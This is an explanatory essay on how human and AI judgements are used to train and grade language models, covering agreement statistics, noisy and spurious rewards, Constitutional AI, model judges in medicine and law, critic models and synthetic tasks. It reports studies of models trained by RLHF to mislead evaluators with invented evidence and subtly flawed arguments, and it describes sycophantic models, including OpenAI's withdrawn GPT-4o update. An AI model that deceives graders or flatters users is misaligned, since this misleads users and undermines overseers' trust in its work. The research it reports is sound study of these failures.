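The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two people give the same verdict. This can look impressive when one verdict is much more common than the other. If two reviewers each approve 90% of tasks at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

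$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two reviewers agree on 85% of tasks, kappa is only 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17. The InstructGPT contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. With chance agreement at 50%, their kappa was about 0.45, which is much better agreement relative to chance despite the lower percentage.

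High agreement between experts doesn't prove that they are right. Two reviewers who each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and make their mistakes independently, will agree 68% of the time. If they trained at the same school and always make the same mistakes, they will agree 100% of the time but be no more accurate.

The same point limits the value of majority voting. If three independent reviewers are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

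$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

The vote cuts the error rate from 20% to about 10%. But a vote can't correct errors on questions that mislead everyone, such as one where a popular textbook is wrong. If half of each reviewer's errors are of this kind, adding reviewers soon makes little difference.

| Reviewers | All errors independent | Half of errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
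| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 87% | 80% |
| 5 | 94% | 89% | 80% |

Reviewers are likely to make the same errors when they see the same faulty reference answer, follow the same instructions or consult the same chatbot. Three engineers reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI accepted it, yet later reviewers still found problems. The engineers may have lacked evidence that was available to the later reviewers. For example, it is much easier to notice that a test demands an unstated function name after a model has written a correct fix and failed the test.

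The rule for combining verdicts also affects the result. Experts rechecked questions in biology, chemistry and health for the Humanity's Last Exam organisers, who reported disagreement on about 18%. Counting every question to which even one expert objected raised the figure to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. Much of the apparent dispute between the two groups therefore came from the number of objections needed to call a question faulty.

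Where people differ in taste, a majority vote discards useful information. If 60% of doctors prefer a cautious reply and 40% a more direct one, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the two replies' scores about 0.41 apart. If the firm records only the majority's choice, the reward model learns as though every doctor had preferred caution. To measure how strong a preference is, a laboratory needs the separate votes, which cost more because several people must judge each pair.

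### Judges who can be fooled

A careful expert can still approve a wrong answer, and training a model on human approval can make this more likely. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

In one task, a model based on Llama 2 answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it with RL against reward models built from human judgements. They then gave 35 evaluators from Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was correct. The evaluators earned twice as much for a correct decision as for a wrong one.

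Evaluators' approval of the model's answers rose by 9.4 percentage points with one reward model and by 6.0 with the other, but the answers became hardly any more accurate. With the reward model made for this task, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the model's training and 65.1% afterwards. Their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. The trained model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to make consistent arguments with subtle flaws.

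In the other task, ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Training the model raised the students' approval rate by 14.3 percentage points, again with hardly any gain in correctness, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points. The trained model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually look for. Some programs passed every test the students tried but were still wrong.

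The programming result is weaker evidence about human feedback itself. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. Passing those tests correlated with the students' verdicts almost as strongly as one student's verdicts correlated with another's (0.59 compared with 0.63). But the model learned from a deliberately weak test, so the experiment partly shows what training on any weak test would do.

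The time limits matter too. People with no time limit supplied the correct answers to the reading questions, so careful readers could evidently find them. A lawyer with an hour to check a memo should do better than a teacher with three minutes. But the models in the experiment had only about 7 billion parameters, and larger models can write more persuasive arguments. The result is most relevant to projects that keep cutting the time per task, as workers at Mercor described.

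Flattery can win an evaluator's approval. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) analysed a public set of human preferences and found that agreement with the user's stated views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. When a user held a mistaken belief, evaluators sometimes preferred a well-written answer that supported it to one that corrected it. Wen and colleagues cite other research showing that an answer's confidence or length can also lead people to approve it despite its flaws.

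Later evidence comes from ordinary users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025), participants talked to a model about personal conflicts. They rated the flattering answers as higher in quality and trusted the flattering model more.

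Paying experts should help with flattery, since a doctor who grades someone else's conversation has no personal stake in whether the model agrees with the patient. It helps less with persuasive errors in the doctor's own field. To catch these errors, the expert needs time, sources and, if possible, a reference answer written before seeing the model's attempt.

### Experts who use chatbots

A laboratory that pays for human judgement may receive a chatbot's output instead. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise the abstracts of medical papers. The researchers recorded keystrokes to detect pasted text and trained a classifier to recognise machine-written summaries. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

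In a follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues found that the rate of model use was about 30% when workers were given no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use models and blocking copy and paste cut the rate by about half. The machine-written summaries were good but resembled one another. The workers' own summaries sometimes left out more of the essential information, so a ban can lower quality.

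Survey research has the same problem. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that 34% of participants recruited through Prolific, an online research platform, said they had used a language model to answer open-ended questions. People probably under-report this. These figures come from people doing small tasks for modest pay, whereas professionals at data firms earn more, have a better job to lose and are watched more closely. But expert tasks take longer to write, which makes a chatbot more tempting, especially when a firm cuts the time limit, as one did for the retail specialist Dzieza interviewed.

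Data firms' bans on chatbots are hard to enforce. Blocking paste is impractical when a consultant has to build a spreadsheet. Monitoring software covers only the computer it runs on, so a person can read an answer from a phone and type it in. Reviewing the work is a better safeguard, but a reviewer who uses the same chatbot will tend to overlook its errors.

Whether chatbot use matters depends on which part of the work it replaces. It may do little harm when a model fills out background emails for a simulated company. But a model is especially unlikely to write a correct reference answer if the laboratory ordered the task because models get it wrong.

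### How much do wrong labels harm training?

Random errors by a grader mostly slow learning down. Suppose the grader fails a good attempt with probability $m$ and passes a bad one with probability $f$. A good attempt then earns $1 - m$ on average and a bad one earns $f$, so the average difference is

$$(1 - m) - f = 1 - m - f$$

If a grader gives every good attempt a reward of 1 and every bad attempt 0, the difference in average reward is 1. If it misgrades 10% of the good attempts and 10% of the bad ones, the difference falls to 0.8, and at 40% it falls to 0.2. Good attempts still earn more on average, so the model can learn the right behaviour from enough attempts. Lv and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed 40% of the rewards while training a Qwen model on mathematics. The model reached 72% accuracy, compared with 75% for one trained on clean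 rewards.

Errors in expert tasks are rarely random in this way. If the official answer is wrong, every attempt is graded against the same error. If no attempt matches it, they all score 0, and the laboratory only wastes computing. But if one attempt in a group of 16 makes the same mistake as the expert, it gets an advantage of about 3.9 under GRPO, and the training program reinforces the mistake.

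A test can also be too strict, in which case a model may be able to pass only by guessing or remembering what the original programmer did. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. RL on such a task would reward the model for remembering the repository.

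Tests that are too lenient are probably worse than tests that are too strict, because no one can tell from the scores that they reward incomplete work. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) compared the two kinds of error in simulated environments where a model that reads images and text rewarded an agent's progress. Rewards given by mistake reduced the agent's final score more than rewards withheld by mistake. The tasks differed from office work, but the result gives laboratories a reason to look hardest for lenient graders. People may still be better than AI at finding them. In SWE-bench Pro, engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, while the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%.

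One experiment found that a model can improve without correct labels, but the effect depended on the model. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on MATH-500, a standard 500-problem test. Correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding a particular wrong answer raised it by 24.1, and rewarding attempts at random raised it by 21.4. Models from other families, such as Meta's Llama, gained little or got worse with the wrong-answer and random rewards.

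Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the gain must come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues pointed to Qwen's habit of working through problems in code, which helped even though it couldn't run the code. During training with random rewards, the share of answers that used code rose from 65% to over 90%. They traced the effect to clipping, the limit GRPO places on sudden large changes. Clipping tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often. When they removed it, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain.

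Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed instead that Qwen had seen the test during pretraining. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems published after Qwen's release, Qwen completed none. Wu and colleagues also found that much of the apparent improvement came from how they presented the questions. The untrained model did badly in the standard chat format, and training partly restored the accuracy it already had without that format.

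To rule out memorisation, they generated new arithmetic problems and repeated the training. Correct rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, while rewarding wrong answers and penalising right ones quickly damaged the model's ability. These results match the formula above, in which random rewards make the average difference 0 and reversed rewards make it −1.

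Memory may not be the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studied random rewards using training problems that do not appear in Qwen's listed sources. It argues that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's choices are. Less variety can also leave a model with poor solutions, so the paper does not treat it as a substitute for informative rewards. However, the list of Qwen's sources may be incomplete, and training on new problems doesn't remove old test answers from a model's memory. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory explanation and claims to have found the layers where training activates memorised answers. But it treats any question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as memorised, so it partly assumes its conclusion.

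On either explanation, random rewards bring out what the model already knows. They can't teach it a tax rule it has never seen, or which of two competent contracts a good lawyer would prefer, which is what laboratories hire experts to teach. The experiments also make it harder to judge whether a purchased dataset was worth its price. If a model's score rises after training on expert tasks, a laboratory can train a second copy of the original model on the same tasks with random rewards and test both on unpublished problems. Only the difference between their scores is evidence that the experts' grading taught the model something.

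## Can models replace the people who demonstrate and grade?

Models already write most ordinary demonstrations, and their comparisons of everyday answers can train another model about as well as human comparisons. In specialist work, models match experts on some tasks and fall well short on others, and a developer needs experts to grade the models' work to find out which. Every replacement so far still uses some human input, though usually much less than before.

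### AI feedback in place of human comparisons

In AI feedback, a language model makes the preference comparisons that contractors used to make. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced the method to train a model to handle harmful requests without paying people to label harmful answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced those labels with 16 short principles, which they called a constitution.

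The first half of the training produces demonstrations. It starts with an assistant that human feedback has trained only to be helpful, so it also helps with harmful requests. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommends an app. Asked what is harmful or illegal about its answer, the model replies that the hack would invade the neighbour's privacy. The researchers then ask it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against the hack. The model revises each answer four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time. A pretrained model then learns to imitate both the revisions and ordinary helpful answers, which are included so that it stays useful.

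The model's criticisms of its answers were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and large models did about as well when they rewrote their answers without criticising them first.

The second half replaces the contractors' comparisons. The newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model is given both as options in a multiple-choice question, along with a principle, such as choosing the answer that a wise and friendly person would be more likely to give. The probabilities it assigns to the two answers become the label. If it gives answer A 70% and answer B 30%, the reward model learns that A is somewhat better, rather than that A is right. Training then proceeds as it did for InstructGPT.

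The researchers also had the feedback model reason in writing before it chose. It then nearly always chose one option with near certainty, and the model trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better.

Crowdworkers from Surge AI compared the finished models and found that, at a given level of helpfulness, the model trained on AI feedback was less harmful than one trained entirely on human labels. But the comparison was uneven, because the model trained on human labels had been trained to a standard that Anthropic no longer wanted. The workers who labelled the older human data were instructed to pick the less harmful answer, so they often rewarded a flat refusal to discuss the subject. For the final test, Anthropic told workers to prefer answers that explain the objection.

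The result is weak evidence that AI labels are better than human ones, but it shows a practical advantage. To change a standard, a developer can rewrite a few sentences instead of collecting tens of thousands of labels again. In Bai and colleagues' work, too much training led the model to scold users and to tell many of them that they were valued and cared for. People noticed this when they read the answers, and the researchers then rewrote some principles to discourage it.

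People still wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a model used examples of such prompts to write another 140,335. People also made 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness, about 43% of the comparisons used to train the reward model. They made about 18,000 more for the final test.

The experiment couldn't show how well human and AI labels each work alone, because the reward model learned from both. Lee, Phatale and colleagues compared them directly at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They trained copies of a small PaLM 2 model with RL, some using a reward model fitted to human comparisons and others using one fitted to comparisons by a much larger PaLM 2. Models tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the larger model judged every pair in both orders and the researchers averaged the results. Human evaluators then compared the trained models with a baseline trained only on demonstrations.

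| Test | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the baseline's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies to harmful prompts rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 76% | 88% |

Evaluators preferred the model trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies, and neither result was statistically different from an even split. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining human and AI labels did no better than using human labels alone.

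The AI labeller did not have to be larger than the model in training. When the two were the same size, evaluators still preferred the trained model's summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time. When the researchers dropped the reward model and had the small labeller rate each attempt from 1 to 10 during RL, the figure rose to 74%. This avoids relying on a reward model trained only on answers from before RL began.

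The tasks were everyday conversation and summarising Reddit posts, both of which an ordinary reader can judge. The experiment therefore suggests that models can replace the kind of contractor who worked on InstructGPT, but it provides little evidence about whether they can replace a lawyer. Lambert notes that developers have since extended the same approach from comparisons to testing and rubric-based rewards, where the lawyer's judgement matters more.

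### Demonstrations from a stronger model

To make synthetic demonstrations, a developer collects prompts and has a strong model, the teacher, answer them. The developer then discards the bad answers and trains another model, the student, to imitate the rest. The student learns from these answers the same way it would from human demonstrations.

Stanford's Alpaca showed in 2023 how cheaply a model could produce demonstrations. The researchers started with 175 tasks written by people and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to produce 52,000 demonstrations for less than $500. That was four times as many as InstructGPT's contractors wrote. But OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 on comparisons it paid people to make, so Alpaca indirectly learned those people's idea of a good answer.

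A student model can also pick up the teacher's style without acquiring its knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated the students' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. But in more targeted tests, the students closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the imitation data did not cover well.

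Imitation works better when the data covers the skill in detail. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with the help of R1. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with large-scale RL instead. R1 had learned much of its reasoning from problems with checkable answers, so in this case the smaller model depended less on contractors' taste and more on the people who had written the problems and recorded the answers.

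This is why synthetic demonstrations help a laboratory that is catching up more than one that is leading. The leader has no stronger model on the market to copy. It can use one of its own, but it has to train that model too. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that some of the synthetic data came from Anthropic models that are not on the market.

A laboratory can also let a model attempt a task many times and keep only the successful attempts as demonstrations. Training on these can teach the model to do reliably what it previously managed only occasionally. A person doesn't need to write the answer, provided there is a way to tell which attempts succeeded. When an order consists of tasks that every current model fails, there are no successful attempts to keep, so a person has to demonstrate the work.

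### GDPval and the automatic grader

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of office work in 44 occupations, directly compares a model judge with professionals. It covers well-paid, mostly digital occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Task writers needed at least four years of experience and had to pass a video interview and a background check, then complete training and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten.

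Each expert wrote a request based on real work, attached any files it needed and supplied a finished piece of work. OpenAI's models screened the tasks for obvious faults, but the experts decided what to change. Tasks then went through an average of five human reviews. The full set contains 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI published 220 of them. On average, a published task takes a professional about nine and a half hours and represents nearly $400 in wages.

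Professionals did the main grading as well. Someone from the same occupation received the request and the files, then ranked two or more pieces of work without being told whether a person or a model had made each one. Graders may have recognised some models anyway, since Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Each comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI sampled each model three times per task and had three experts grade each sample, so testing one model on the published tasks took 1,980 comparisons, or about a year of full-time work for one person.

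Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models, all from 2024 or 2025. Experts judged its work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

OpenAI also built an automatic grader based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons. A verdict counts as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if it prefers the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between a human verdict $H$ and an automatic one $A$ is

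$$1 - |H - A|$$

Averaged over the published tasks the grader could handle, it agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. If an expert prefers the model's work and the grader calls a tie, that counts as half an agreement.

Random guessing would give 50% on this measure. Experts exceeded that by 20.8 points and the grader by 15.7, so despite the difference of only five points, the grader captured about three quarters of the agreement that experts reach beyond chance. The grader agreed less with experts when it assessed work by OpenAI's more capable models, and Patwardhan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. Experts also agreed with one another most about weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's, so grading becomes harder for both experts and the grader as models approach professional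 quality.

The experts' verdicts are also imperfect. When other experts re-examined work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's, they preferred the model's work in about 23% of their ratings. This is a stronger argument for using several experts on each task than for using one automatic grader.

The grader could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks. Some required internet access or a programming language it couldn't run, and it handled sounds other than speech poorly. OpenAI published it as a cheap substitute but still recommends human experts for grading.

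### Model judges in medicine and law

Most of the 2026 research on model judges in specialist fields concerns medicine. For *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues collected 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to answers by clinicians and AI models. They then had general-purpose models use the published rubrics to mark answers to five kinds of case.

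| Cases | Agreement between physicians | Best general-purpose judge |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult diagnoses from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| NEJM Healer cases | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Emergency patients at a Boston hospital | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Landmark Diagnostic Cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Grey Matters cases on managing patients | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

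The best judge matched the physicians on three of the five tasks, but no single model did so on all of them. On the Landmark cases, GPT-5 and Claude agreed with physicians only 30% and 28% of the time. Claude gave the difficult diagnoses an average score of 71%, compared with the physicians' 88%, but scored the emergency cases higher than they did. A developer who used one judge for all medical training would get strict grades on some tasks and lenient grades on others, and would need physicians' scores to notice.

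A small number of those scores can greatly improve a model's agreement with physicians. Buckley and colleagues trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on between 2 and 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians on the difficult diagnoses rose from 82% to 92%. On the Landmark cases, training on 93 scored answers to two cases raised it from 46% to 61%. Showing the model examples in the prompt instead was unreliable and lowered its agreement on the NEJM Healer cases from 76% to 67%. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, similarly reports that a purpose-trained judge scored 0.83 for agreement with physicians on macro-F1, compared with 0.76 for GPT-5.1.

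This is the best evidence that developers can manage with far fewer expert grades, though they still need some. The trained judge also reproduces faults in the expert grades it was trained on. In one borderline case, it gave GPT-5 a high mark for a diagnosis based on a few words of the case, and Buckley and colleagues suspect that it had learned a physician's leniency. They also found that, after reading about 40 words, GPT-5 could earn credit on 42% of the difficult diagnoses if the right answer could appear anywhere in a list of ten, but only 12% if just its first choice counted. A lenient rubric may be good enough for comparing models, but a model trained with one would learn to list more guesses.

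Model judges from different companies can make the same mistake. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested whether models responded appropriately when a case lacked important facts. Four model judges approved responses 14 to 32 percentage points more often than the stricter of two clinicians, so adding judges did not help. The sample had only 50 items, and the clinicians agreed only moderately with each other. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a larger comparison in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining judges helped little.

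One possible cause is that model judges give too much weight to wording. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), six medical experts and a DeepSeek judge compared answers with reference answers and agreed substantially, with a kappa of 0.65. Where they differed, the experts tended to focus on clinically relevant errors, while the judge relied more on how closely the wording matched the reference. RL with such a judge could teach a model to use the expected phrases even when its answer contains a dangerous mistake.

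LLM judges sometimes disagree with experts because experts disagree with each other. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), which covers 49 articles, reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks. On complex reasoning, judges agree with experts only about as well as experts agree with each other, and the review treats this as a limit that better judges cannot overcome. Expert disagreement does not fully explain the gap in the Grey Matters cases, where physicians agreed on 95% and the best judge still fell 11 points short.

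Some results are more favourable to model judges. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a test built from Chinese online consultations, the judges agreed with a panel of physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another. GPT-5's chance-corrected agreement was 0.77 on positive criteria and 0.92 on negative ones. Outside medicine, *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) asked experts to compare research reports written by AI. A GPT-5.5 judge matched an individual expert's choice 68% of the time, compared with 58% for two experts matching each other, but the test used only ten pairs of reports. Models can also save experts time by writing rubrics, though *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) still recommends that clinicians write enough of them to check the rest.

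Evidence from law is thinner. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) had models judge whether selected passages explained the outcome of cases at the European Court of Human Rights. The models reached at best fair agreement with a legal expert and often contradicted one another about the same document. The experiment used 30 documents and older open models, so it is weak evidence about the models that a leading laboratory would use as judges.

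### People who grade with a model's help

A laboratory can keep the expert as the judge and have a model point out possible faults. This could help the expert catch persuasive wrong answers like those that fooled evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., OpenAI, 2022) tested whether a model's criticisms help people find flaws in summaries. People who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The criticisms also helped with summaries that other people had deliberately written to mislead.

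OpenAI later trained a model to critique computer code, as McAleese and colleagues describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one, so the model could learn from known bugs. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The model also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated as flawless.

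But the critic sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. A person working with the critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. In this task, the person helped mainly by rejecting false alarms, which takes less time than finding bugs but still requires a programmer. Both experiments measured the quality of the reviews, not whether a model trained on them was better.

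A harder problem arises if models become better at a task than the people who supervise them. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a version of this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels. The share of the performance gap that the large model recovered is

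$$\frac{\text{trained on weak labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{trained on correct labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If a supervisor scores 60%, and a larger model scores 75% when trained on the supervisor's labels but would score 90% when trained on correct ones, the larger model has recovered half of the gap. GPT-4 recovered about half on language tasks labelled by a supervisor at the level of GPT-2. Adding a term to the training objective that favoured GPT-4's own confident answers raised the share to nearly 80%. GPT-4 already had much of the knowledge the tasks required, and training on even faulty labels taught it which knowledge to use.

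On preference comparisons from ChatGPT's own training data, the large model typically recovered only about 10% of the gap. This task is the closest to an expert's grading, so the experiment gives little reason to think that cheap, less skilled graders could replace specialists. The analogy with people is also imperfect, because a large model may ignore a small model's random errors more easily than a mistaken belief that most human graders share.

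### Users as unpaid graders

Users constantly judge a product's answers by pressing a thumbs-up button or by accepting or deleting a suggested line of code. A developer can turn these actions into rewards without hiring anyone, and the users usually know what they wanted.

Cursor, a code editor, gives a clear example in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025). The editor suggests changes as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts one by pressing the Tab key. Suppose that Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the programmer is at least 25% likely to accept it. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for making a suggestion is

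$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%, so the model learns to make no suggestion when $p$ is lower. Cursor reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The company has many millions of suggestions a day to learn from, which few expert data firms could match. But a programmer may accept a line and discover a week later that it contains a bug, which the reward doesn't reflect.

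Users can more easily reward the wrong behaviour in conversation, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April, three days after completing the release. The company said it had made several changes, including adding a reward based on users' ratings, that each looked helpful alone but did harm together.

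OpenAI's account, published that May, also shows how the update got through testing. The update did well in automatic tests, and a small group of users rated it favourably in a trial. Some of the expert testers asked to judge the model's character had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to rely on the test results and user ratings. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to give testers' impressions more weight. The users' approval had helped to cause the problem, so collecting more of it could not have revealed the fault.

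### What developers say they still use

Developers publish little about the people they pay. According to Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the company works with data platforms whose workers choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, but it therefore still pays people to make preference comparisons. The same seems true for the later Claude Mythos 5.2, since thezvi, reviewing that model's system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the section on training.

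Anthropic's summary of training content mentions prompts and preference data used in RL, private datasets bought or obtained from third parties, and synthetic data. According to the summary, training may also include conversations, when users send feedback or otherwise allow it, and data from employees' use of internal models. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 also lists material from users and human trainers among the model's training data.

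None of these documents gives the number of workers, the hours they worked or the share of grades that came from models. Anthropic's list of what its paid workers do leaves out writing tasks and rubrics, although Kourabi and Patel believe the company buys environments from more than a dozen firms. Those environments may fall under private datasets, which the summary describes only as covering diverse domains and content types.

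## Can training tasks be made without human authors?

Models can now produce tens of thousands of training tasks with little or no human writing, as long as a program can check the results. These methods still depend on things people made for other reasons, such as competition problems, software with its tests, and web pages. There is much less evidence that models can produce training tasks for work that needs judgement.

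### Reasoning without demonstrations

DeepSeek's R1-Zero showed that a model can learn to reason through hard problems without human demonstrations. DeepSeek started with a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped the usual stage of training it to imitate worked answers. A short instruction told the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer. Programs rewarded correct answers and the right format, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, used these rewards to update the model. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the researchers suspected that imitating people's reasoning would keep the model from finding better methods.

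On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average competitor's. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each problem. During training, the model's answers grew longer, and it checked and corrected its own steps more often.

People had written most of the problems, though. DeepSeek's reasoning questions for RL included 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 8,000 software bugs, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, some generated by programs. The company left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to check whether they are correct. The base model's pretraining data also contained a great deal of worked mathematics and code, as well as many answers by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it did not add deliberately.

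R1-Zero sometimes mixed Chinese and English within one piece of reasoning, its answers were hard to read, and it was weak at writing and general questions. So DeepSeek brought people back for R1. It had R1-Zero solve thousands of problems and kept the correct, readable attempts. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style, a model used their versions as examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results. Annotators later checked reasoning that a model had written for tasks such as translation.

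| Test | R1-Zero | After imitating the rewritten examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 71.5% |
| Chat answers preferred by a model judge (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 87.6% |

The rewritten examples made the model much better at following instructions but worse at mathematics. DeepSeek attributes the decline to the small number of examples. Further RL restored the mathematics score, but the science score never fully recovered. The human work evidently improved how the model responds to users more than it improved its reasoning. Some of that improvement also came from a model, because DeepSeek-V3 made the 66,000 comparisons used to train the reward model for helpfulness.

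### Tasks mined from existing work

R1-Zero removed the need for demonstrations but still required tens of thousands of problems. Developers have since automated much of the work of making problems. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a model released eleven months after R1, gives unusually detailed counts of the tasks in which the model used tools.

| Kind of task | Number | Environment | Source of the prompt |
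|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | real | generated |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | real | existing material |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | real | existing material |
| General tool use | 4,417 | generated | generated |

Models wrote the prompts for about 64% of these 85,267 tasks, but only 5% had both a generated prompt and a generated environment. The rest used real search engines, real programming tools or problems people had already written.

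DeepSeek drew its software tasks from millions of pairs of bug reports and fixes on GitHub. It used rules and a model to select those with a sensible description, a fix and a set of tests. An AI agent then installed each project and ran its tests before and after the original programmer's fix. DeepSeek kept a task only if the fix made at least one failing test pass and no passing test fail. This shows that the task can be solved, but it doesn't catch tests that require a function name the task never states, because the original fix uses that name. OpenAI found tests like this in SWE-bench Verified.

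Developers sometimes have problems but no tests for checking the solutions. For R1's programming examples, DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two contest websites that keep their tests private. It had a model write programs that generated candidate tests. It then threw out any test that a known correct solution failed, and favoured tests that caught known wrong solutions. No person wrote these tests, but the method relies on the right and wrong answers that many contestants had already submitted, so a developer could not use it for a kind of task that nobody has attempted.

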